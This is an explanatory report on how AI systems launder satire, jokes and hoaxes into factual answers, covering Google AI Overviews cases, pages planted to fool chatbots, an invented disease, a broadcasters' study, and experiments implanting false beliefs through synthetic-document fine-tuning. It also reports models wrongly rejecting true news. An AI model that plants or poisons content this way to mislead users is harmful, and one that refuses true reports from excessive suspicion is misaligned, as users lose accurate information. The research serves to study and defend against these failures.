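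Local knowledge seems to matter, because Betoota's jokes often depend on Australian politicians, recent events and slang. All four small models identified the target better on The Onion than on Betoota with both prompts, though in one case by only 0.01 points. The gap was wider for the choice of narrator, where the judge accepted 74% of Llama's answers on The Onion and 46% on Betoota. Web searches didn't remove the difference. Familiarity with American satire is a plausible explanation, but with only one publication from each country, the cause could equally be Betoota's style or choice of subjects.

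The scores for targets are the most reliable. Three annotators rated 50 of Llama's answers and agreed well about the targets, but poorly about the explanations and the types of narrator. The prompt labelled the articles as satire, so GPT-5.6's nearly perfect explanations don't show whether it would have detected the satire without that label.

### True stories that models reject

A system that treats every odd or gossipy story as unreliable will make the opposite mistake of rejecting some true ones. In 2009, it would have rejected the celebrity news site TMZ's report of Michael Jackson's death, which came nearly an hour before the television networks confirmed it.

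*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, May 2026) tested whether leading models call real entertainment news fake more often than real hard news, such as reports on crime or politics. It used 1,421 real entertainment stories and 379 real hard-news stories from GossipCop, a collection of true and false articles mostly about celebrities. Each model had to label each article real or fake from its text alone. DeepSeek-V3.2 called 17.5% of the entertainment stories fake, compared with 7.4% of the hard news. For GPT-5.2 the figures were 20.9% and 12.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash rejected very few stories of either kind and showed no meaningful difference between them. Their low rates don't prove better judgement, since a model that called every story real would reject no true ones.

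A gossipy style doesn't seem to be the main cause of the rejections. Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 of the real entertainment stories as hard news. DeepSeek then rejected 10% of them, the same share as before, while GPT-5.2's rejections rose from 22% to 32%. The rewriting also shortened the articles by about 40%, so the test didn't isolate the effect of style.

Lai also read the models' reasons for 85 mistaken rejections. In about a third, the model mainly objected that nobody could verify a claim about someone's private life. In another quarter, it mainly distrusted entertainment journalism as a genre. In both cases, the model treated a lack of proof as evidence of falsehood. Most of these stories were ordinary celebrity news about divorces and holidays, so the rates of mistaken rejection could be higher for true stories that sound absurd.

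### The trade-off between the two errors

Suppose a model gives each article a suspicion score and rejects those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more satire but also rejects more true stories. The number of true stories rejected for each satirical one caught depends on how common satire is among the articles.

For example, in Lai's results, DeepSeek caught 51.3% of 347 fake entertainment stories and wrongly rejected 17.5% of the real ones. The fake stories, from GossipCop, are false reports rather than satire, but the same calculation applies to satire. The table applies these two rates to 1,000 stories.

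| False stories among 1,000 | False stories caught | False stories missed | True stories rejected | Share of rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 257 | 243 | 88 | 75% |
| 100 | 51 | 49 | 158 | 25% |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 173 | 3% |

When only 10 stories in 1,000 are false, nearly all the rejections are mistakes. Raising the false-alarm rate by one percentage point would wrongly reject about ten more true stories in every 1,000, while raising the catch rate by one point would catch one more false story in every 10,000. A search system that rarely retrieves satire therefore needs a very low false-alarm rate, even if it misses some jokes. A system that summarises posts from a humour forum can flag posts as satire much more readily.

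Better judgement can reduce both errors at once. Lai told DeepSeek to act as an expert fact-checker of entertainment news and gave it the 249 stories it had wrongly rejected. To allow for the model's inconsistency, Lai also repeated the original prompt, and DeepSeek changed its answer on 94 of the stories even at a temperature of zero. Of the 155 that it rejected again, the expert prompt corrected 77. With the expert prompt, DeepSeek caught 53.9% of fake stories, slightly more than before, though the difference could be due to chance. The same prompt didn't help GPT-5.2. In a small pilot, it corrected 3 of that model's 33 errors and introduced 7 new ones.

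### Would better recognition end laundering?

It is natural to expect laundering to disappear as models get better at recognising satire. For recognition to prevent it in a particular case, four things must be true:

1. The model sees enough of the text to judge it.
2. The text it sees contains a cue that it is satire.
3. The model considers the genre without being asked.
4. Its judgement affects the answer.

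An invented example shows how much depends on steps other than labelling. Suppose the model has enough text to include a usable cue in 80% of cases, considers the genre in 70% of those, and acts on a correct judgement 90% of the time. If its judgements are correct 90% of the time, recognition prevents laundering in about 45% of cases. Perfect judgement would raise this only to about 50%. The model might avoid some of the remaining errors in other ways, such as by already knowing that the claim is false.

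A model may miss satire when a retrieval system passes it only extracts from a page. Developers can largely solve this by fetching the whole page, but a model that answers from its weights has no page to examine. In the *Phare* test, Le Jeune and colleagues gave the models only a question, so a model could recognise the joke only if it remembered the article or found the premise implausible.

A model that sees only an edited headline or a sober summary may have no joke left to recognise, so it would have to find the original or check the claim against other sources. Lai's results show that guessing from the text alone is a poor substitute, because a true story about someone's private life can look just as unverifiable as an invented one.

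The best evidence on whether models judge a statement without being asked comes from arithmetic rather than satire. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) tested four small models on school maths problems with unsupported statements added, using 150 problems in each condition. One problem asked for a total in dollars but originally gave no price. When the added statement was that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that it could not calculate the total because the problem contained no financial information. When the added statement was that Jones sold each item for $3, the model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42.

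The four models were 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to point out that the problem couldn't be solved from the information given when the added statement contained a number they could use. The gap was smaller in larger models but didn't disappear. In a related test with reading passages, models sometimes gave the wrong source for the invented figure by attributing it to the passage. Satirical claims can often be used in the same way, since "Italy will send the Carabinieri" directly answers the question about French institutions.

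Not all of these responses were failures. Madiraju did not tell the models in the main experiment to reject unsupported statements, and it is normal to accept what someone says for the sake of a calculation. The added prices were also unsupported rather than false. The results show that these models check a statement less when it lets them finish the task. This is more worrying when the statement comes from a retrieved page than when it comes from a user.

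Models that reason before answering seem to have a similar weakness. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025), which covers models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, reports that reasoning models were better at correcting false claims that users put to them explicitly, but had no statistical advantage when the falsehood was a premise of the question. The two tests used different material, which may explain some of the contrast. Still, we would expect this contrast if models check a claim mainly when someone asks about it.

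A model may also detect a problem without acting on it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a component of a model's internal activity that was strongest on satirical and sarcastic reported speech. This is evidence that a model can represent satire internally, but it doesn't show that the component influences answers to factual questions. Similarly, during training, models can recognise a disclaimer and still learn the claim it denies.

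*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested four chatbots on questions with false premises, and measured separately whether a model pointed out the falsehood and whether it reached the right answer. GPT-5 pointed out 36% of the false premises and answered 19% of the questions correctly. The two abilities didn't always go together, since a model could reach the right answer without mentioning the false premise, or point it out and still answer wrongly. Four models are too few to establish how strongly the abilities are related.

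The scoring in *Phare* creates a similar difficulty. If a question is absurd, such as one about the first canine president of the United States, the model must not play along. If the question is reasonable and only the satirical answer is absurd, any other answer passes, even an incorrect one. A model that has never seen the satire can therefore pass without recognising it. The test measures whether a model repeats satire, which is what matters to the user, but it can't show whether a model that fails missed the satire or recognised it and repeated it anyway.

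Instructions about length also affect whether models repeat satire. Le Jeune and colleagues tested 17 models on 876 items based on satirical material, some with a neutral instruction and others with a request for a short answer. Eleven models did significantly worse when asked to be brief, with scores falling by up to 20%. A brief answer leaves little room to explain that the question rests on a joke, so a model may omit a correction it would otherwise have made. All 17 were of an older kind that does not reason before answering, and newer models may be less sensitive to such instructions.

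One possible remedy is to make the model judge the question before answering it. Madiraju told the smallest model, Gemma 4 E2B, to label each question "answer", "ask" or "reject" first. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. A larger model or a better prompt might do well, but a labelling step does not guarantee that the model will label correctly or use the label.

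## Satire, jokes and hoaxes repeated as fact in AI answers

People who type a question into a search engine rarely ask whether the pages behind the answer are jokes, so the system has to detect jokes without being asked. Google's system failed to do this in May 2024, just after the company gave everyone in the United States AI Overviews, which are answers that a language model writes from search results and that appear above the links. Within two weeks of the launch, users were sharing an AI Overview that recommended eating rocks.

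### How The Onion's joke became Google's advice

The joke reached Google's users in five steps:

1. In 2021 The Onion ran a headline about geologists who recommend eating at least one small rock a day. The A.V. Club's *Google’s AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion* traced the wording of Google's answer to it.
2. ResFrac, a company that makes geological software, had a copy of the article on its website. The Journal (2024), an Irish news site, reported that Google's answer cited this copy.
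3. Someone asked Google how many rocks to eat, a question that few web pages treat seriously.
4. Google's search system retrieved the ResFrac page because it matched the question.
5. The model condensed the page. Its answer credited geologists at UC Berkeley with the advice that "you should eat at least one small rock per day". It also cited a fictional doctor and suggested hiding rocks in ice cream or peanut butter.

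The second step caused much of the error, because a program that judges a page by its address would treat a geological software company as a plausible source on rocks. The answer kept one sign of a source, the mention of UC Berkeley, but The Onion had made up that attribution, just as it made up the Gallup poll that Fars repeated. The answer was also still absurd, which is why people laughed at it and shared it.

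In a blog post later that month, Google blamed a data void, a question on which the web has little serious material. A search engine ranks whatever pages exist, so one comes first even when none is good. On most questions about diet, pages from doctors and health agencies rank far above jokes. No dietitian had published a recommended daily intake of rocks, so The Onion's joke came near the top. The AI Overview repeated a second Onion joke in a similar way when someone searched for the colour of highlighter the CIA uses. It answered "black", which The A.V. Club traced to an article from 2005.

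Google had designed AI Overviews to include only information that top web results support. This rule helps stop a model from inventing facts, but it didn't prevent the rocks answer, because a top result did recommend eating rocks. Checking that an answer matches its source doesn't reveal whether the source is a joke.

The search system was at fault as well as the language model, because it chose the wrong page before any model rewrote it. The journalist Tom Warren, quoted by The Journal, noticed that the same advice had appeared in Google's featured snippets, an older feature that shows a short extract from a web page above the other results.

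Another AI Overview from the same weeks suggested mixing about an eighth of a cup of Elmer's glue into pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. The suggestion came from a joke posted on Reddit about ten years earlier. Cooks have surely written plenty of serious advice about pizza, so the question wasn't a data void, and nobody had moved the joke to a more respectable site. The clues that it was a joke were the forum setting and the commenter's obscene screen name, which aren't part of the advice itself. The assurance that non-toxic glue will work reads like a sincere tip, and a reader has to know that glue isn't food to see the joke.

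Google said it had made more than a dozen technical changes, including these:

- It improved the detection of nonsensical questions, which should not get an AI Overview.
- It limited the use of satire and humour.
- It limited the use of forum posts and other user-written content where they could give misleading advice.
- It restricted AI Overviews for types of question where they had not been helpful.

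The first two changes address the rocks answer and the third addresses the glue answer. But a system has to recognise satire to limit it, and a list of satirical websites would have missed the ResFrac copy. Google didn't explain how its detection works. According to The Journal, Google was also switching off AI Overviews by hand for individual questions that had produced bad answers. A user who repeated a famous search and got no AI Overview therefore could not tell whether the general changes worked.

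### An April Fools' joke and a planted page

Nobody seems to have published a systematic retest of AI Overviews on satire, but two later cases involve the same product. The first began on 1 April 2020, when Ben Black, who runs a community news site in the Welsh town of Cwmbran, published *Four roundabouts in Cwmbran* in Cwmbran Life. According to the story, a resident had worked out that the town had 33 roundabouts in 12 square kilometres, or 2.75 per square kilometre, and Guinness World Records had accepted this as a new record, ahead of Milton Keynes with 1.46.

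The story's arithmetic is correct, and its tone is much like that of ordinary local news. The resident proposes new lyrics for a Welsh rap group, but real local stories include sillier details. The best clue was the date, which journalists missed. The news agency UPI (2020) ran the story as news the same day, crediting Cwmbran Life.

In 2025 Black found an AI Overview that presented the record as real. Silicon UK's *Google AI Presents April Fool’s Joke As True* reported that Google was looking into it, and that Yahoo News UK still had a 2020 article online that treated the joke as true. Such copies make AI systems more likely to repeat a joke as fact, because a system that checks whether sources agree may count several versions of one joke as independent reports.

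Black's page now has a note at the top identifying it as an April Fools' story, but accounts differ on when he added it. TechSpot (2025) reported that he added it a day after publishing the story in 2020, while Silicon UK reported that he added it after discovering the AI Overview. If TechSpot is right, the note had been there for about five years when Google's answer left it out, perhaps because the model used a copy that lacked it. If Silicon UK is right, the page had no note when Google generated the answer.

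In the second case, from February 2026, the joke was a deliberate test. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, spent about 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, with 7.5 hot dogs at a made-up contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews were repeating the ranking. Anthropic's Claude did not, though Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* said it might just have been slower to pick up the page.

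Sometimes the chatbots mentioned that the page might be a joke. Germain then added the words "this is not satire", and after a while the chatbots seemed to take the page more seriously, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. This was one person's impression, and the answers might have changed over those days anyway. If the added words did cause the change, the models misinterpreted them. A careful reader would become more suspicious, because anyone can type such a denial and real news reports hardly ever contain one.

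When Gizmodo repeated the test, AI Overviews answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT first produced a list of hypothetical champions. When pressed for real information, it traced the claim to a single misleading or humorous source and linked to Germain's page. By then the BBC's report and other articles explaining the trick had filled the data void, so these answers may not mean that either system had become better at recognising jokes.

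Germain had planted a second page, about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. While interviewing him for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the podcast host Kendra Pierre-Louis searched for the topic. The AI Overview named a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who directed traffic with hoops, and an officer in Miami who could keep three hoops spinning. Germain had invented both officers. The companies had already told him they knew of the problem and were working on it, but the general weakness remained.

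Debunking a joke may also help it spread. Katie Notopoulos, a journalist at Business Insider, published a page that named her the winner of a later contest, but a chatbot kept naming Germain as champion. Germain thought the main reason was that more pages mentioned his claim, including the BBC article that called it false. If so, the search system counted a denial as support. This is only his guess, and the difference could also be due to how the two sites ranked.

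Companies use the same method to advertise. Germain found AI answers that repeated a cannabis brand's false claim that its gummies had no side effects. Pages that make such claims are closer to hoaxes than to jokes, and they contain no humor that could help a model identify them as false.

### A disease with jokes in its methods section

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, deliberately created a data void by inventing a disease. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints about "bixonimania", a condition that supposedly discoloured the eyelids of people who spent too long in front of screens. Nobody else had written about it, so any search for the name would lead to the team's pages.

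The team filled the preprints with signs that they were false. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström described several of them:

- The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "the Lying Loser".
- He worked at a university that doesn't exist, in a city that doesn't exist.
- One title called the work something like "A Real BS Design".
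- The methods section stated that the whole paper and its 50 patients were made up.
- The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and a Professor Ross Geller, who is a character in the sitcom *Friends*.
- The funders included the Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*.

Chatbots soon described the disease as real. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which drew on reporting in *Nature*, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024. Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted it. Some of these answers were responses to questions that named the disease, and others to questions about eyelids discoloured by blue light.

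Questions that named bixonimania are weaker evidence than questions that only described symptoms, because a chatbot may accept any disease a user names. To measure how much its own pages contributed, the team would have needed to ask about a second invented disease with no web pages. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbots suggested conjunctivitis and allergies first, and bixonimania only after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned her screen time. A typical patient with sore eyes would probably have heard about several real conditions before bixonimania.

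Osmanovic Thunström designed the project to show students how web pages enter training data through Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. But the answers of April 2024 more likely came from retrieval, because the pages were then at most about four months old and developers usually need longer than that to train and release a model. Retrieval might also explain why some of the jokes disappeared, since a system that searches for passages about eyelids is unlikely to select the acknowledgements. Missing the title or the admission in the methods section is harder to excuse.

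Some researchers missed the signs too. A peer-reviewed paper cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, though she reported no before-and-after measurements. The citation also made the claim look better sourced, since readers of the journal article would see a reference in the usual format, with no mention of the Starship Enterprise. The preprint server has since taken both preprints down, but their removal does not change the text of the journal article.

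### Satire in answers to ordinary news questions

Few serious pages discuss eating rocks or hula-hooping police, but satire has also turned up in AI answers about subjects that news organisations had covered thoroughly. A large study found this in *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, produced with the BBC and published in 2025.

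Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in May and June 2025. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The organisers did not try to trick the assistants, and they preferred questions that many of the broadcasters had covered. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible.

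Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They checked each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own. An issue counted as significant if it materially affected that aspect of the answer. For accuracy, this meant errors that could materially mislead the reader.

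| Type of problem | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| Any of the five | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy | 20% |
| Context | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% |

An answer with no direct link to a source counted as having a significant sourcing issue even if every statement in it was true, so the 45% is not the share of false answers. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, partly because 42% of them had no direct links. Across the other three assistants, the sourcing figure was about 18%.

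The results are also old for such fast-changing products. ChatGPT was then running GPT-4o, and Gemini was running 2.5 Flash. The share of BBC-checked answers with a significant issue had already fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but no 2026 round seems to have appeared.

Radio France found two of the satire cases. In one, it asked Perplexity why people hate Tesla, and part of the answer came from a satirical column. Perplexity wrote that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla could now provoke hostility and even make the owner feel ashamed. Nothing marked this as satire, and the rest of the answer was factual. The claim is also believable, and probably true of some families, so it is much harder to recognize as satire than the advice to eat rocks.

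Radio France also asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had done a Nazi salute. Gemini cited a satirical radio segment called "Charline Explodes the Facts" and offered a comedian's lewd pun about Musk's right arm as evidence. It named the broadcaster and the programme but didn't mention that the segment was comedy. It also altered another line from the segment, and its link led to a video from *The Telegraph*, a British newspaper, that contained none of this material. Radio France's evaluator objected that the chatbot was spreading false information in the broadcaster's name. When Dutch broadcasters asked Perplexity the same question, it linked to De Speld, a satirical news site, without identifying it as satire.

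The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) sorts the errors into numbered categories. Five of them are useful for describing lost signals.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| 4.1 Opinion without a clear sign that it is opinion | Copilot turned a Czech politician's praise of NATO into a statement of fact |
| 4.2 Opinion credited to the wrong person or organisation | Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Hungary's Viktor Orbán |
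| 6.6 Inappropriate category of source | Perplexity used the satirical column about Tesla |
| 6.7 Source with inadequate editorial control | ChatGPT used a Reddit thread to explain voting in eastern Germany |
| 6.13 Inaccurate or unverifiable claim about a source | Gemini credited statements to CBC News but linked to no CBC page |

The rocks answer would fit category 6.6 and the glue answer 6.7. The toolkit lists satire as a sourcing problem, but the main study also listed the Musk answer, which presented satire as fact, as a failure to separate opinion from fact. A single joke repeated as fact can therefore count towards two of the percentages, and neither shows how many cases involved satire.

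### How often it happens

A growing number of people could see such answers. In a worldwide Reuters Institute survey, 10% of respondents used AI chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier (Advanced Television, *Trust in news hits record low*, 2026). But nobody appears to have published a deployed product's laundering rate, which would count only the answers that draw on satire or another non-factual source.

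Individual cases can't show how often AI answers repeat jokes as fact, because nobody knows how many similar questions the systems answered correctly. The famous cases are also unrepresentative. People share an answer about eating rocks because it is obviously absurd, but hardly anyone would share a false answer about roundabouts. The roundabout error came to light because the joke's author happened to see it. Counting viral examples therefore probably misses many believable errors, which are more likely to mislead. It can also include errors that never happened, since Google reported that many of the screenshots shared in 2024 were fake.

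General error rates count correct answers too, but they combine errors of every kind. Supercar Blondie's *AI was told about a fake disease and it didn't take long* reports that the *New York Times* found about one AI Overview in ten to be inaccurate. That figure counts an outdated fact the same as a joke presented as true. A company could halve it by keeping its facts up to date, even if its system still presented the same share of the jokes it retrieved as true.

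The broadcasters' study has the same limitation. It describes at least three answers that used satire without labelling it, about 0.1% of the 2,709. The real share could be higher, because the EBU chose these cases as illustrations and did not count all of them. Even a complete count would not be enough to calculate the laundering rate, which also depends on how many answers used satire and labelled it correctly. If only these three answers drew on satire, the rate would be 100%, but if another 27 did so and labelled it, the rate would be 10%.

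The *Phare* benchmark starts with a known set of satirical claims but involves no retrieval, so it can't show what happens when an AI product fetches a satirical page.

In 2024, Google mainly replied that such questions are rare. It wrote that before the screenshots spread, practically no one had asked how many rocks to eat. Ryan Meade, a Google policy manager, told Irish legislators that the misleading results mostly came from searches for uncommon information with few results. This explanation is probably true of the rocks question, but it leaves much unexplained.

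One problem with Google's reply is that rare questions add up. If people ask 100,000 different odd questions ten times a day each, that makes a million searches a day, though no single question looks common. Google reports receiving billions of searches a day, many of them new. The reply also concerns how often people ask such questions, but the rate at which the system repeats satire, jokes and hoaxes as fact depends on how it handles the questions it gets.

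Some of the questions were common. People often want to know why the cheese slides off their pizza, and the broadcasters took their questions about Musk and Tesla from real searches. Satire can enter an answer to a common question whenever a system fails to filter it out or label it, even if many serious pages are available.

The figures in Google's post don't show how often AI Overviews repeat jokes or satire as fact. Google reported a content policy violation on fewer than one in every seven million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. A wrong answer counts as a violation only if its content is harmful, obscene or otherwise forbidden, and Google did not say whether the advice to eat rocks counted. It also wrote that AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, which had recommended eating rocks too, but it gave no accuracy figure for either.

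The companies could use their own records to measure how often answers that draw on satire repeat it as fact, but a simple random sample would be inefficient. If one answer in 10,000 drew on satire, they would have to examine about a million answers to find 100 that did. Some of the broadcasters' journalists also reported that checking a single answer could take several hours.

A company could reduce the work by starting with searches that are likely to retrieve jokes, such as those whose results include known satirical sites, humour forums or pages published on 1 April. To find copies like ResFrac's, it could compare the retrieved text with satirical articles. Reviewers would then judge whether each answer presented the joke as fact, and the company would weight the results by how often people make each kind of search. With 100 independently sampled answers that drew on satire, the margin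 of error would be about ten percentage points either way, before allowing for the weighting. That would be enough to distinguish a system that presents most of the jokes it uses as fact from one that presents few of them that way.

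## What models learn from training text labelled false or fictional

When a model answers from its weights instead of a fetched page, signs that a satirical article or a novel isn't literal can affect the answer only through what the model learned from them during training.

A disclaimer is text in or beside a document that labels its content as false, fictional or synthetic. Even one sentence can be enough to make a human reader who notices it interpret everything below it differently. Training a language model includes no step for treating the text below a disclaimer differently.

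### Why a label need not limit what a model learns

The argument has five premises:

1. Training rewards a model for predicting the next word, whether or not the text is true.
2. A disclaimer is simply more text in front of the claim. The model can use it to predict later words, as it can use any other text.
3. If the document then says that cakes bake at 450°F, the model still scores better by predicting "450".
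4. The model can improve that prediction in two ways. It can learn that "450" follows disclaimers of this kind, or it can make "450" more probable whenever baking temperatures come up.
5. Both ways score equally well on documents with the disclaimer. Only other text, such as ordinary recipes that say 350°F, makes the second way costly.

A label may therefore limit what the model learns, but the training objective doesn't guarantee that it will. In Lewis's terms, a reader stores "In fiction F, φ", but a model may store φ without the prefix.

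A toy model with two adjustable numbers, a and b, shows how this could happen. Let the log-odds of the false answer be a + b·d, where d is 1 if there is a disclaimer and 0 if there isn't. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so 0 means a probability of 50%. Start with a = −4 and b = 0, so the false answer has a probability of about 2%. If every training document has a disclaimer, a and b affect the prediction equally, so each training step changes them by the same amount. Suppose training raises the log-odds to +4, or about 98%. Then a and b have each risen by 4, which brings a to 0, so the model gives the false answer half the time when there is no disclaimer.

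Adding documents that give the true answer without a disclaimer would lower *a* again, and *b* would then account for the labelled documents. A real model has billions of weights and doesn't have to split the change evenly between them, so only experiments can show how much a label limits learning.

### Implanting false facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ran the most detailed experiments. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model further on many machine-written documents that assume a chosen claim is true. They chose 24 false claims in four grades of plausibility, two of which depend on the model's knowledge cutoff (the date its training text ends).

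| Grade | Example | What the model already knew |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history that contradicts the claim |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts it on inspection |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
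| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |

For each claim, Slocum and colleagues began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true, including supporting evidence and consequences. A language model then planned and wrote news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents set in that world, and revised them once. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) each. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture, usually with one false claim per model.

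They also put the same short marker at the start of every synthetic document. Together with the web pages, the marker made the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. It had little effect on whether the model asserted the claim when the subject came up.

"Belief" here is shorthand for a set of measurements. Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model used the claim, whether it held to the claim under pressure, and whether its internal activity resembled its activity for true statements. They tested use with tasks that depended on the claim but didn't mention it. The model trained on the cake claim had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They applied pressure by telling models that their training had included something false and asking for answers from first principles,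 and by having a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

The trained models used the false claims at high rates and mostly held to them under pressure, except when the claims were egregious. Some produced counterarguments that cited details from the invented world. More reasoning time didn't help Qwen3-32B, which changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Egregious claims had a less stable effect. The model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

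Slocum and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Standard truth probes classified most of the implanted claims as true. A stricter probe, trained to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, caught most of the falsehoods but missed all of the after-cutoff claims and three of the five before-cutoff claims. This probe relied partly on features linked to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may store some implanted claims a little like suppositions. The probe also relied on features for how normal a text is, but that might only reflect the synthetic documents' frequent use of words like "surprising".

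The results for after-cutoff claims are harder to interpret because the untrained model already favoured many of them. Slocum and colleagues had picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so the false claims that these events hadn't happened sounded more likely. The scoring also left out ambiguous answers, so it could fail to show that a model had become less certain without reversing its answer.

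Direct questions alone don't show how far a model relies on a false claim. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents and asked them about the content. The models gave the false answer 95.8% to 100% of the time. But in a game that required a choice based on the same fact, training on false documents raised the share of false choices by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with training on matched truthful ones. One possible reason is a lack of variety in the training text. When Slocum and colleagues varied the number of prompts used to generate the documents, greater variety made little difference to answers to direct questions but greatly increased use of the claim in answers to indirect ones. Even if a model rarely uses a laundered claim elsewhere, repeating it in a direct answer is enough to mislead a user.

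Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on misleading Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Models generated claims that people had been arrested for arson even when they didn't retain the posts' inflated number of arrests. Misleading wording about arrests can pass on this false impression even when the training text gives the accurate count of 24.

### Disclaimers and pretending

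Slocum and colleagues then clearly labelled the training text as false. A short disclaimer said the document was synthetic and someone had inserted it to make models believe something false. A longer one also summarised the claims and pointed out which parts were untrue. A third called the text a "fake document from Makebelievistan". In other runs they replaced the documents with chats between a user and an assistant, and in some of these they told the model to pretend.

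| Training text | Label | Effect on belief |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Short disclaimer, detailed disclaimer or "Makebelievistan" | Lower for egregious claims, little or no change for the rest |
| Chats | Disclaimer in the user's question or the assistant's reply | Lower for egregious claims, no change for the rest |
| Documents | Statement that the claims are false, with an instruction to pretend they are true | No belief in egregious claims, and lower belief in the others on one test |
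| Chats | The same statement and instruction in the system prompt | No belief in any grade of claim |

A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation to set the model's behaviour. Slocum and colleagues removed the system prompt before testing, so the models in the last row answered in their usual way.

The disclaimers failed even though the models, when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, easily found the disclaimer and recognised that the content was false. The original Llama model also rated the unlabelled documents on most subjects as obviously machine-written, and still learned from them. Models can recognise satire without taking it into account when they answer a question, and something similar seems to happen in training.

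The results also fit the toy model. Disclaimers worked on egregious claims, where the trained model had plenty of other text contradicting them, and failed where it had less or none. The 40,000 web pages were a general sample, so few could have mentioned Roman concrete.

Real satire usually has cues throughout its wording, while the synthetic documents were sober and persuasive below the first lines. Satirical claims also rarely appear in 40,000 documents that all agree. A label might have more effect when the text under it also looks unserious, but these experiments don't test that.

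Signs of a reliable source made little difference either. Slocum and colleagues had a language model rewrite the documents so that the people and institutions in them were famous and credible, believable but fictional, or missing. All three versions produced about the same level of belief in the false claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also changed the documents more extensively. Under other training conditions, models can learn to rely on particular source tags.

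Consistency and repetition had a larger effect. The researchers started with poor documents that contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents agree with one another and state the claim more directly raised belief in it substantially, while making them look more realistic raised it much less.

### Why pretending may work when a disclaimer doesn't

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction to pretend puts the model into a role, and that training then changes the part of the model that plays roles while leaving alone the part that normally answers truthfully. They inferred this from the models' answers, so it remains a hypothesis about what happens inside the models.

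The idea resembles Searle's account of fiction, in which a novelist only pretends to assert things. The instruction to pretend puts the model in the novelist's position, whereas a disclaimer puts it in the reader's position, where it still has to predict someone else's confident sentences.

A different explanation comes from inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model shows less of it afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025) attributes the effect to reduced pressure on the model to change when the instruction already makes it behave as the training text requires. The model may then show the behaviour only when some trigger is present.

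A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), subtitled *Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment*, sketches the mathematics. In simplified form:

change in ordinary answers = k × (rate the training text requires − rate the instruction already produces)

Here k is the share of the change that carries over from the training context to ordinary use. Suppose k is 0.5 and the training text requires the false answer 98% of the time. If a model starts out giving the false answer 2% of the time after reading a disclaimer, training must raise that rate by 96 points, and 48 of those points carry over. If an instruction to pretend already produces the false answer 90% of the time, training must raise the rate by only 8 points, and 4 carry over.

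Those numbers are invented, but another test by Slocum and colleagues supports the reasoning. Telling the untrained model to pretend was enough to make it give false answers to direct questions, whereas a disclaimer gives it no reason to do so.

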